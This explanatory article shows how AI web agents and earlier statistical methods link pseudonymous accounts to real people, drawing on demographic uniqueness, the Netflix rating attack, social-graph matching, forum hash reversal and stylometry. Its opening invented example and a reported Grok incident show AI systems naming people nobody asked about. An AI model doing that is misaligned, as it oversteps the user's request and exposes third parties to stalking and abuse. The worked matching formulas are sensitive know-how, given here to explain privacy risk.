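# How AI web agents link pseudonymous accounts to real people

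## What a pseudonym protects, and what it means to break it

Many people write, program and trade online under a lasting pseudonym. Connecting a pseudonym to a real person used to take a patient human investigator, but web agents can now do much of that work. These agents are large language models (LLMs) that choose their own searches, open pages and decide when they are done. They sometimes connect a pseudonym to a person without being asked.

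In an invented example, a user choosing software for a company project asks a web agent whether an open-source library is well maintained. The agent opens the library's code repository and finds regular releases, quick replies to bug reports and a single maintainer, who signs everything with the same made-up handle. A library that depends on one person is a risk, so the agent looks into the maintainer. It finds an old hobby forum where somebody with that handle mentioned a home town and a first job, and then a staff page at a small firm that fits both. The agent's answer starts with the release history and goes on to give the maintainer's full name, employer and forum account, where the maintainer once wrote about a divorce.

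The maintainer's account on the code repository is a pseudonymous account, meaning it has a lasting name that is not its owner's public identity. When the agent concluded that the repository account and the forum account belong to the same person, it linked them, which it could have done without learning who the person is. It then deanonymized the accounts by connecting them to the employee on the staff page. Deanonymization means connecting a pseudonymous account or an anonymous record to a real person. The user had asked about software, so all of this was incidental linking, which is linking by an agent whose user asked for something else. It would still have been incidental linking if the agent had left the name out of its answer. The link would then appear only in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, searches, opened pages and final answer.

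### Anonymity and pseudonymity

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) distinguishes "anonymous" from "pseudonymous", which are close to synonyms in everyday speech. Under its definitions, a person is anonymous when an observer cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set. A pseudonym is any identifier other than a real name, and a person who uses one is pseudonymous whether or not it hides who they are. A novelist whose pen name fools nobody is therefore still pseudonymous, but not anonymous. It is also possible to be anonymous without a pseudonym, as somebody who leaves one unsigned comment on a busy site may be.

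People accept the weaker protection because they need a lasting name. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that complete anonymity would prevent any useful two-way communication. A stable handle lets the library's users know that whoever signed this month's release also fixed last year's bug, but it also links all the posts made under it. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guidance document from the Internet Architecture Board, says a pseudonym is stronger when observers can link less personal data to it, when it is used less often and in fewer contexts, and when its owner chooses new pseudonyms for new actions. A maintainer who followed all of this advice could not build a reputation, because no name would be used for long enough.

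Anonymity also depends on who is looking. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume an observer who forgets nothing, so the anonymity set around a given act can shrink over time but normally cannot grow. A large set also doesn't protect everyone in it. A hundred thousand programmers might have had the skill to write the library, but if the evidence already points to one of them, adding another hundred thousand doesn't make that person harder to identify.

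For most of their definitions, Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that the observer learns nothing about the sender from the content of a message. This simplification is sensible for engineers who want to hide who is communicating with whom, but it leaves out the material that language models are best at reading. A forum post about a home town can identify its writer even if it was sent over a perfectly anonymous connection.

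In the library case, the agent started with an account and found the name behind it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, associate this direction with doxxing, the publication of somebody's identity or private details against their will. Deanonymization can also start with a name and find a hidden account, as when a stalker knows who the victim is and wants to find what the victim writes elsewhere. Lermen and colleagues also study linking two pseudonymous accounts without naming their owner, which lets an adversary pool what one person has written on different platforms or at different times.

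The direction matters because strangers who have read the posts start from the account and learn the person's name, whereas employers, relatives and former partners start from the name and find the posts. The second group often has more power to do harm. The agent's answer about the library helps both groups. A colleague who knows the maintainer's name but has never heard of the library could use that answer to find the posts about the divorce.

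### Who relies on pseudonyms

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that secure anonymity can be life-saving for some whistleblowers, victims of domestic violence, human rights workers, and queer and trans young people who are not out in their local communities. In another article, EFF explains that connecting a legal name with an online LGBTQ identity makes it much easier for stalkers and abusers to find the person offline. The threat alone may lead people who cannot use their chosen identity to leave social media and lose the community they had there.

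The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil-society groups, surveyed people about Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. About two-thirds of respondents said they would not feel safe using their real names, according to an article from the Women's Media Center. The survey was exploratory, so this figure applies only to the people who answered, not to Facebook's users in general. One respondent, a trans survivor of domestic abuse, wrote, "There are potentially dangerous people I don't want to find me."

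Exposure can also limit a person's access to banking and travel. A sex worker writing for The Society Pages, a sociology site, explains that nearly everyone in that line of work uses a pseudonym, because a bank can close an account or border officials can refuse entry after a web search ties a legal name to pornography.

According to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. The performer said the legal name became public only through Grok, and that other automated tools then copied the private details across the internet. If that account is right, a correction from xAI could not have undone the damage, because xAI did not control the copies.

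Supporters of real-name rules believe that people behave more civilly under their own names. The Belfer Center's *why online anonymity matters* disputes this, arguing that Facebook's real-name policy did not reduce abuse and that removing anonymity harms activists, researchers and journalists, among others. Some harassers and fraudsters do hide behind pseudonyms. But an agent that looks up a library maintainer has received no complaint and has no victim to protect, so accountability gives it little reason to name anyone.

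Many people who use pseudonyms have far less at stake than those in these examples. They may not want clients to read what they wrote at nineteen. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, a technologist at EFF, told CyberScoop that people want pseudonymity for many reasons and should not all have to become experts in evading a dedicated adversary.

### Practical obscurity

Until recently, practical obscurity protected most people who used pseudonyms. This is the protection that public information has when it is scattered and hard to assemble. A good investigator could often have identified the person behind a pseudonym in a few days, but nobody was going to pay for the work. Hartzog and Selinger (2013), in *Obscurity*, trace the phrase to a 1989 US Supreme Court decision and explain that information is safe to some degree when it is hard to obtain or understand, because all but the most determined and well-equipped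 searchers give up.

One of their examples is a newspaper that used public records to publish a map of gun owners. Many people did not see how this could violate anyone's privacy, since anyone could already get the records. Hartzog and Selinger answer that the effort of obtaining and combining the records had protected the gun owners, and that the newspaper had done that work for every reader. They say pseudonyms also create obscurity, as do privacy settings, invisibility to search engines, and remarks that only a small circle will understand.

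Obscurity is a large part of what people mean by feeling private online. *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) cites empirical research showing that internet users rely on obscurity perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy. In *On the Right to Obscurity*, Hartzog includes among the interests at stake being able to speak without fear that every word could later count against the speaker.

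A pseudonym's protection depends on how expensive it is to identify the person behind it, and that cost has fallen. Suppose that naming the library's maintainer would take a person twenty hours at $50 an hour. Somebody with a lawsuit or a grudge might spend the $1,000, but somebody comparing software libraries would not. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) puts the cost of having an agent compile a comprehensive profile of one person at less than $3. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write that the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation before. Their agent matched professional investigators at 18 times lower cost. Lermen and colleagues add that the models don't need superhuman insight to do this, since they pick up the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognise, for much less money.

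Incidental linking weakens the protection in a second way. Effort deters only people who are deciding whether to make it, and in the library case nobody decided to look for the maintainer. The user paid for an answer about software, and the search for the maintainer added a few cents at most. Having no enemies therefore doesn't protect the maintainer. Hartzog and Selinger anticipated something like this when they wrote about a new Facebook search tool. They objected to popular talk of "stalking" because it implied that the problem was people with bad intentions. They expected many of the harms from lost obscurity to be accidental, and warned that well-intentioned searches could cause them too.

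### Precision, recall and abstention

How much danger a pseudonym is in depends on how often the people and programs that try to break it get the right answer. An identifier, meaning here anyone or anything that puts names to accounts, can name the wrong person or name nobody, and a single success rate would blur the two. Researchers therefore use separate measures:

- Precision is the share of the identifications made that are correct.
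- Recall is the share of identifiable targets that the identifier correctly identifies. A target is identifiable if its true match is somewhere in the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts among which the identifier looks.
- Abstention means declining to name a match because the evidence is too weak. An abstention lowers recall and leaves precision alone.

Suppose two identifiers each receive the same 100 pseudonymous accounts, and every account's owner is in the candidate pool. The counts are invented.

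| Identifier | Right names | Wrong names | Abstentions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 of 100 = 40% | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| Abstains when unsure | 27 | 3 | 70 | 27 of 30 = 90% | 27 of 100 = 27% |

The identifier that always guesses unmasks more people, but the one that guesses less often may be more dangerous because nine in ten of its names are right. A blackmailer using the first identifier gets 100 names, most of them wrong, and can't tell which are right. Checking each name takes time and money, which restores some of the practical obscurity people used to have. The second identifier's list needs hardly any checking, and the people on it can no longer believably deny the match, as anyone on the first list still could.

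For bystanders the comparison is less clear. The first identifier wrongly names 60 people and the second only three, but each of those three is in a worse position than any of the 60, because readers tend to believe a source that is usually right. An answer like the one about the library makes this worse, since the maintainer's name appears next to release dates that are easy to confirm, and a user who never asked for the name has no reason to check it. Even a prominent person can struggle to escape an identification. A Washington Post essay by the journalist James Harkin, which appeared in Greek as Skai.gr's *Όταν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη καταργεί το δικαίωμα στην ανωνυμία* (2026), describes a New York Times investigation that used AI techniques to argue that a British computer scientist was probably the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, which he denies.

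Some web agents already decline to name anyone when given certain profiles. Lermen and colleagues tested one such agent on 338 profiles from the technology forum Hacker News, and it named somebody for 251 of them and was right about 226. The owners of these profiles had openly published their names, which the researchers removed for the test. People who never tried to hide are probably easier to find, so Lermen and colleagues accept that tests of this kind may overstate recall, the share of profiles correctly identified. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to the real world, because a well-calibrated agent should not guess wrongly more often on ordinary profiles than on test profiles. They conclude that any name such an agent gives is likely to be correct, whatever the setting.

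That conclusion depends on how many of the accounts have an owner in the candidate pool. Suppose the two invented identifiers now work through 1,000 accounts, of which only the original 100 have an owner in the pool. The one that always guesses still gets 40 right, but out of 1,000 names, so its precision falls to 4%. The one that abstains still gets 27 right and three wrong among the original 100. If it also names somebody for one in every hundred of the other 900 accounts, that adds nine wrong names, and its precision falls from 90% to 27 of 39, or 69%. This drop happens because true matches are rarer, not because the identifier is less careful. Lermen and colleagues note that when a match is very unlikely to exist, any guess is probably false. A precision figure from a test in which every account has a match is therefore close to a best case for a search of the open web, where the right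 person may have left no trace under their own name.

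## Matching records by the facts they share

A few ordinary facts are often enough to narrow the possible owners of an account to one person. Suppose a pseudonymous writer lives in a city of 1,000,000 people and mentions an occupation, a birthday (without the year) and a hobby. If one resident in 500 has that occupation, about 2,000 people remain. About one in 365 of those has the same birthday, which leaves about 5.5. If one person in 50 has the hobby, the expected number falls to 0.11.

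The 0.11 is the expected number of residents besides the writer who fit all three facts by coincidence, so there is about a 90% chance that the writer is the only match. If the writer lied about the city, a search there will usually find nobody, but about one time in ten it will find a stranger who fits.

Researchers often do this calculation in bits. A fact that half of all people share carries one bit, because it halves the pool, and a fact that one person in N shares carries log₂ N bits. The occupation carries 9.0 bits, the birthday 8.5 and the hobby 5.6, for a total of 23.1. That is 3.2 bits more than the 19.9 needed to single out one person in a million. The result is the same as before, since 2 to the power of −3.2 is about 0.11.

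Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that, by the same calculation, 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth. Several data points, none of them unique to a person, can together identify someone as well as a name does, an idea they trace back at least 60 years. The studies that turned this idea into practical attacks date mostly from 2000 to 2013, and none of them needed a language model to make a match.

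Multiplying the shares, or adding the bits, assumes that the facts are independent, which they often aren't. If the occupation is marine biologist and the hobby is diving, perhaps half of the people with the job also have the hobby. The hobby then adds one bit instead of 5.6, and the estimate for the city rises from 0.11 matching people to 2.7. Assuming independence can also make a combination seem more common than it is. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Many people in Chicago were born in 1954, but in that postcode a birth date in 1954 was nearly enough to identify someone. Sweeney concluded that the rarity of a combination generally can't be predicted from the rarity of its parts. Measuring it requires counting the combinations in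 the actual population.

### Birth dates, postcodes and places

Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Hospital records that some states released without names also contained the postcode, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could match them and find a named person's diagnosis. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that the combination of these three facts was likely to be unique for 87% of the US population. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the postcode, and 18% with the county.

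The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle had no definite explanation for the gap but suspected it came partly from how the 1990 census tabulated ages by postcode.

Sweeney's counting rule probably contributed as well. She divided the residents of each postcode into age bands and counted everyone in a band as identifiable if the band had no more people than possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. But if 4,380 people were spread across these combinations at random, only about 37% would have one to themselves. Golle instead assumed births were spread evenly across the year and calculated how many people would share a date.

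A rough calculation in bits also supports the lower figure. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, the mathematician Cook calculates that postcode, sex and birth date together carry 29.7 bits, treating them as independent. Singling out one person in today's US population takes about 28.3 bits. With a margin of only 1.4 bits, roughly three people in ten would still share their combination with somebody else.

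A unique record in a dataset can be linked to a name only if the person also appears under their own name somewhere else. Sweeney later tested this on volunteers who had put their DNA data online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the volunteers had given their postcode, birth date and sex, and that Sweeney's team named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project that held the data confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as matches.

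Making facts less precise protects people well when a record holds only a few of them. Golle found that giving the month and year of birth instead of the full date cut the share of people who could be uniquely identified from 63% to 4.2%, and that giving only the year cut it to 0.2%. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that this kind of protection fails when a record holds hundreds or thousands of observations of one person, such as films watched or places visited.

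According to Lermen and colleagues' summary, a 2013 study by De Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, are enough to single out 95% of the people in mobile phone data. The owner of a pseudonymous account can reveal such points without noticing, for example by complaining about a delayed train one morning and praising a concert a week later. To link these points to a name, someone would also need the phone data and a way to tell whose phone it was.

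Adding more people to the dataset doesn't prevent re-identification. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates the risk at 22% or more, even when positions are known only to about a square kilometre and times to about an hour. The United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data treats 5% as the acceptable limit.

### The Netflix attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It published about 100 million dated ratings from 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, with the names removed. Netflix assured subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find their own records even if they knew all their ratings, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed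 that a stranger who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings could often find that subscriber's record.

The attacker starts with a known person and looks for that person's record. The attacker needs to know a few films the person has seen and roughly how and when the person rated them, though some of these facts can be wrong. They could come from a chat at work or a public profile on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often rate films under their own names.

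The attacker then gives every record in the dataset a score for how well it fits:

score(r) = Σ w(i) × Sim(aᵢ, rᵢ), where w(i) = 1 / log n(i)

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For each film i, aᵢ is what the attacker believes about the person's rating and its date, and rᵢ is the entry for that film in record r. Sim measures how similar the two are, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise. The weight w(i) depends on n(i), the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a match on an obscure film counts for more than a match on a blockbuster. As with counting bits, this is because a rarer fact excludes more people.

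Suppose an attacker knows of three films in an invented dataset, where 100 subscribers rated film A, 10,000 rated film B and 100,000 rated film C. Using base-10 logarithms, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20.

| Record | Film A (0.50) | Film B (0.25) | Film C (0.20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | match | match | no match | 0.75 |
| Y | no match | match | match | 0.45 |
| Z | no match | no match | match | 0.20 |

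Records X and Y both match two films, but X scores much higher because one of its matches is the obscure film. If X is the right record, the attacker was wrong about film C, but the mistake didn't prevent a correct match.

A high score alone is not enough for a match, because two people with similar tastes can both score highly. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore look at how far the best record is ahead of the second best:

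gap = (best score − second-best score) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If the gap is below 1.5, the attacker names nobody. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between record X and the runner-up is 3, so the attacker names X. If record Y had matched films A and C instead, it would have scored 0.70, and the attacker would have named nobody because the gap would have been only 0.5.

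Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the right record was usually missing. To test the rule in that case, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the attack on a record, deleted that record from the dataset and ran the attack again. With high probability, the attack found the record the first time and returned no match the second time.

In the study, an attacker needed very few film ratings to single out a subscriber's record. Eight ratings single out 99% of the records, even if two are completely wrong and the dates are off by up to two weeks. Two ratings are enough for 68% if the dates are accurate to within three days. For the other 32%, the attacker lacks only about 3 bits of information, equivalent to choosing among roughly eight records. Without any dates, an attacker who is right about six out of eight films can single out 84% of subscribers, as long as the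 films are outside the 500 most-rated. That condition is easy to meet because 90% of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

The method works this well because people's viewing histories differ so much. For most subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had even a moderately similar list of films. The changes Netflix had made to the data did not prevent matching. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the records of two acquaintances and compared them with the ratings on the Netflix website. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one person, and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

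In these tests, however, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's facts from the Netflix records themselves and then added errors. The percentages therefore show how distinctive the records were, but not how many subscribers a real attacker could have found through public sources. They tested a public source only in a small trial with a few dozen IMDb users, because IMDb's terms of service restricted automated collection. Two users matched a Netflix record with gaps of 28 and 15, far above the threshold of 1.5, while nearly all the others had gaps of no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to occur by chance.

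A correct match can cause lasting harm. One of the two users had publicly rated films on IMDb, and the matching Netflix record contained other ratings that suggested the user's political and religious views. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that a person exposed this way can't easily start again under a new pseudonym. If the new account mentions more than a few of the same films, anyone with the dataset can trace it to the old name.

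### Friends, groups and usernames

A person's list of friends can identify them, just as the films they rate can. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) tried to find users of the photo-sharing site Flickr in a copy of Twitter's follower network that recorded only who followed whom, without names.

The researchers began with 150 "seeds", accounts whose match on the other site they already knew. The program took an unmatched account on one site and compared it with each unmatched account on the other, counting how many of the first account's connections it had already matched to connections of the second. It adjusted the count so that accounts with thousands of connections wouldn't automatically score highest, and applied the same kind of gap test as the Netflix attack. It also ran each match in reverse and kept it only if both directions agreed. It then used each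 new match as evidence for later ones. In separate experiments, runs with too few seeds stopped after at most a few dozen correct matches, while runs with enough seeds spread through the network on their own.

Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the program's accuracy on about 27,000 people whose usernames or real names matched on both sites. With more weight given to well-connected accounts, the program matched 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and abstained on 57%. The 12% error rate they report is a share of all these accounts, including those on which the program abstained. Of the matches it did make, about 72% were right and 28% were wrong.

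The wrong answers could still help someone willing to check them by hand, because 41% of them were accounts directly connected to the right one. The results may overstate how well the method works, because people who keep one distinctive name on both sites may be unusual in other ways. The test did not include people who deliberately use different names.

Membership of online groups can serve the same purpose. The scoring formula from the Netflix attack works for any table of facts about people, including yes-or-no entries such as whether someone belongs to a group. On a site with a million accounts, a group of 2,000 and a group of 5,000 would share about ten members by chance. Adding a third group of 10,000 would reduce the expected number in all three to 0.1. Real groups overlap more than this, because somebody who joins a group about chess openings is more likely than most people to join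 one about chess problems. The most revealing combination is therefore small, unrelated groups, such as a village choir and a forum for owners of a rare motorcycle.

Websites sometimes reveal by mistake that posts are connected. Economics Job Market Rumors is an anonymous forum that many economists use for job news, and it is notorious for abuse, some of it aimed at named economists. For most of its history, the site gave each poster a four-character username that changed from topic to topic. *Anonymity and Identity Online* (Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen, 2024) found that the site generated these usernames by applying a hash function to the topic and the poster's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The site's administrator trusted the scheme enough to offer a million dollars to anyone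 who could guess the administrator's own IP address.

An IP address of the common type has only 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, few enough for a computer to try them all instead of running the calculation backwards. A four-character username carries 16 bits, so about 65,000 addresses would produce any given username, and a single post reveals little about where it came from. But a person who posts in several topics gets a different username in each, and each username has its own list of about 65,000 possible addresses. The true address is on every list, while a wrong address has only about a one-in-65,000 chance of being on the next list. Ederer and colleagues computed almost nine quadrillion hashes and looked for addresses that came up within a short period far more often than expected by chance.

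They recovered 47,630 IP addresses and attributed 66.1% of the forum's roughly seven million posts to them. The results passed a simple check, because the method attributed no posts to the large set of addresses that no legitimate internet traffic comes from. About 15% of posts came from university networks, including those of all the top-ranked American universities, which undercut the common claim that most of the forum's users were not economists.

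An IP address does not by itself identify a person, because many people can share one and a single person may use several. In most cases the study therefore linked posts to each other without deanonymizing anyone. Ederer and colleagues published no address except the administrator's, but they acknowledge that linked posts could sometimes reveal who wrote them.

The site changed its username scheme on 17 May 2023, one day after the paper's abstract came out. That protected new posts, but search engines had already copied pages with the old usernames. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* reports that poor anonymization also exposed taxi drivers in New York. Outsiders recovered the taxi IDs from published trip records, and could then follow celebrities' journeys using press photographs that showed the cab's ID.

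### The need for structured data

All of these methods needed either a technical flaw or data that someone else had already organized. Sweeney had columns for postcode, birth date and sex. The Netflix attack needed a table of films, ratings and dates, and the Twitter attack needed a complete list of who followed whom. Lermen and colleagues, who use the Netflix method as a baseline for language models, say this is why pseudonymous accounts on forums and review sites stayed largely safe for so long. The only alternative was a costly manual investigation.

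An ordinary forum account has no such columns. Its owner might write, "Home from the ward at 3 a.m. and the bees still need feeding." A human reader can guess that the owner works in a hospital and keeps bees, but the formula from 2008 can't use the sentence until somebody turns it into entries for occupation and hobby. Somebody would have to do this for years of posts, then collect the same facts about every candidate. Writing style was a partial exception, because a program could measure it in any text without understanding its meaning.

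## Matching accounts by writing style

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, looks for habits that recur across a writer's texts. The classic evidence is function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which connect the other words in a sentence and reveal little about its subject. *More than Word Frequencies* (2012) reports that earlier research found these words distinguish authors better than other features do. Programs also count punctuation marks, grammatical patterns and short runs of characters, which capture spelling, word endings and spacing. In *Pseudpocalypse*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight lists dozens of habits, such as putting spaces around dashes, writing "loose" for "lose", and preferring "the dog you petted" to "the dog that you petted".

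How often someone writes "upon" depends mostly on personal preference, whereas their use of a word like "war" depends on the topic. In 1964, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace relied on this difference to study 12 disputed Federalist papers, essays from the debate over the US Constitution. As dynomight recounts, Madison used "by" more than Hamilton did, while Hamilton preferred "to". Counts like these pointed to Madison as the author of all 12.

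These habits are useful for linking accounts because writers rarely notice them. A person who never mentions an employer or a home town under a pseudonym probably doesn't keep track of how often they write "but". Each habit reveals very little on its own. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers behind the Netflix attack, gives the example of "since" and "because" in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). People use the two words in different proportions, and knowing somebody's proportion typically gives less than one bit of information. A usable profile therefore needs many habits, which takes a fair amount of text.

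### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows introduced the best-known way of combining these counts in 2002. His measure, Delta, compares a disputed text with texts by each candidate author. It originally used the 150 most frequent words, and later researchers have mostly used between 50 and 500, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). The calculation has two steps:

z(i, D) = (f(i, D) − μ(i)) / σ(i)

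Δ(Q, A) = (1/n) × Σ |z(i, Q) − z(i, A)|

Here f(i, D) is the frequency of word i in text D, and μ(i) and σ(i) are the mean and standard deviation of that word's frequency across all texts in the collection. The z-score measures how unusual a writer's use of the word is. Delta is the average difference between the z-scores of the disputed text Q and those of author A, over n words. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author.

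In this invented example, the frequencies are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 56 (−0.5) | 58 (−0.25) | 48 (−1.5) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 7 (2.0) | 4.5 (−0.5) | 6.5 (1.5) |
| while | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 (1.5) | 0.8 (−0.5) | 1.4 (1.0) |

For author A, the differences in z-scores are 0.25, 2.5 and 2.0, which average 1.58. For author B they are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67, so author B is the closer match by Delta. Adding up the differences in raw frequency would have made author A the closer match, with a total of 5.3 against 8.7, because "the" is so common that differences in its frequency outweigh those in the other two words. Using z-scores avoids this by putting the differences for all three words on a comparable scale.

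Scholars still use and adjust the method. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) leaves out pronouns and words that appear in too few of the texts and may be specific to one book. In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) tested new variants on literature in four languages, and one consistently did at least as well as the original.

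Delta suits literary disputes with a few candidates who have each written whole books. One candidate always has the lowest score, even if the real author isn't on the list. Someone trying to identify the person behind a forum account may have only a few hundred words of text and no list of candidates.

### One author among 100,000 blogs

In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested whether writing style could identify an author among 100,000 blogs. Earlier work that relied on style alone had distinguished about 300 authors. The researchers removed a few posts, typically three, from a blog and had a program predict which blog they came from. The program turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, including the frequencies of function words and measures of sentence structure. To keep the test about style, the researchers removed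 signatures and avoided features that would reveal the topic.

The program's first choice was right 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right once in 100,000. The right blog was among its top 20 choices 35% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of text. With only one anonymous post, the program was right about 7.5% of the time. For authors with 40 to 50 known posts, about twice the average, it was right 30–35% of the time.

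The researchers also let the program abstain, based on a measure much like the gap test in the Netflix attack. This raised precision from 20% to over 80% but halved recall, to about 10%.

These figures come from matching posts to the same blog, where the author's subject, mood and readers stay much the same. Someone with a pseudonymous account is more likely to write different things under the pseudonym and under their own name. To test matching across blogs, Narayanan and colleagues found about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on a Google profile. The program received one blog and had to find its partner among the other 99,999. Its accuracy fell to about 12%. When the program could abstain, precision rose to just over 50% and recall fell to about 6%. Even this test was fairly easy, because the program had a whole blog to work from, every blog had a partner in the pool, and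 the owners had not hidden the connection.

### PAN and the problem of topic

PAN is a series of shared tasks in which research groups test their programs on the same data. Several of the tasks have concerned authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. A program gives each pair of texts a score between 0 and 1, and it can abstain by giving exactly 0.5. Some of the evaluation measures reward programs for abstaining on hard pairs.

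In 2020 and 2021 the texts were fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing books, films or shows. The test data for PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021) contained only authors and source stories that were absent from the training data. The best programs still did well, which suggested that fan authors keep their style when they write about a different fictional world. But Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*, could not rule out that something other than style had inflated the scores.

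One likely cause is overlap between the training and test topics. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) point out in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* that two topics can have different labels but much the same content. If a program trains on texts about restaurants, a test on texts about cooking isn't really a test on a new topic. They cite evidence that names and keywords from the training topics reappeared in the test portion of the fan fiction data. A program could therefore score well by learning which authors write about which subjects, then fail on an account whose owner writes about something else.

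PAN's 2022 task was much harder. The organizers used essays, emails, business memos and text messages by 112 people aged 18 to 22, and replaced names and places with neutral tags. Each pair combined two different kinds of text, and the same person wrote both texts in half the pairs. Stamatatos and colleagues report that the best program reached an AUROC of 0.598, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a program gives a random same-author pair a higher score than a random different-author pair.

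A simple program that compared sequences of four characters ranked first overall, but it could barely tell authors apart either. Of 10,478 pairs, it labelled 9,199 a match and only 17 a mismatch, and it gave no answer for the rest. It ranked first more because of the scoring rules than because of any skill at recognising style. The task was also unusually hard, since the text-message samples averaged only about 600 characters. Even so, these results give reason to doubt that a style measured in work emails will identify the same person's jokes on a forum.

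### From counted features to language models

Newer programs learn for themselves which features matter. Many turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings usually place texts with similar content close together, but a style embedding is meant to do this for texts by the same author. Training on many pairs of texts brings the embeddings of same-author pairs closer and pushes the others apart. If one author always writes about cycling and another about tax, the program can tell them apart by subject instead of style. To encourage the program to learn style, Wegmann and others controlled how similar the topics were in each training pair, as Sawatphol and colleagues describe.

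Comparing two accounts then takes only a distance calculation, which is fast enough for very large pools. Language models can combine writing style with what people say about themselves. Lermen and colleagues include writing style among the features their model extracts from posts. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give a model measured stylometric features to reason about and report high accuracy on large collections of news articles.

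A large language model may also need no comparison texts, because its training data already includes much of the web. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested this with unpublished writing and reported the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, identified Piper from 125 words of a draft column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle ran a similar test with an unpublished science fiction novel, and Claude needed 1,132 words to identify her, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

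Both are professional writers with a large body of public work. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran the test on 18,677 texts by a much wider range of people. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, tools, writing samples or list of candidates. The texts were either private or newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them.

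The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers.

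Fable 5.2 also gave the correct username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments, each at least 200 words long. It identified only 26% of users at least once, because the most active users contributed more comments and were easier to recognise. The model was matching each comment to the account that posted it, not to a real name. This resembles the easier of the two blog tests, where the known and unknown texts came from the same place. The result doesn't show how often the model could connect a Reddit account to the same person's writing elsewhere.

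Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a good guide to when it was right. It was right for 27% of the public texts in the study, but for 87% of the quarter of answers in which it stated a confidence of 25% or more. Keeping only those answers would still give the right name for about 22% of the texts, and so lose only about a fifth of the correct names. In the 2012 study, raising precision to a similar level lost half of them.

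### Style, memory and content

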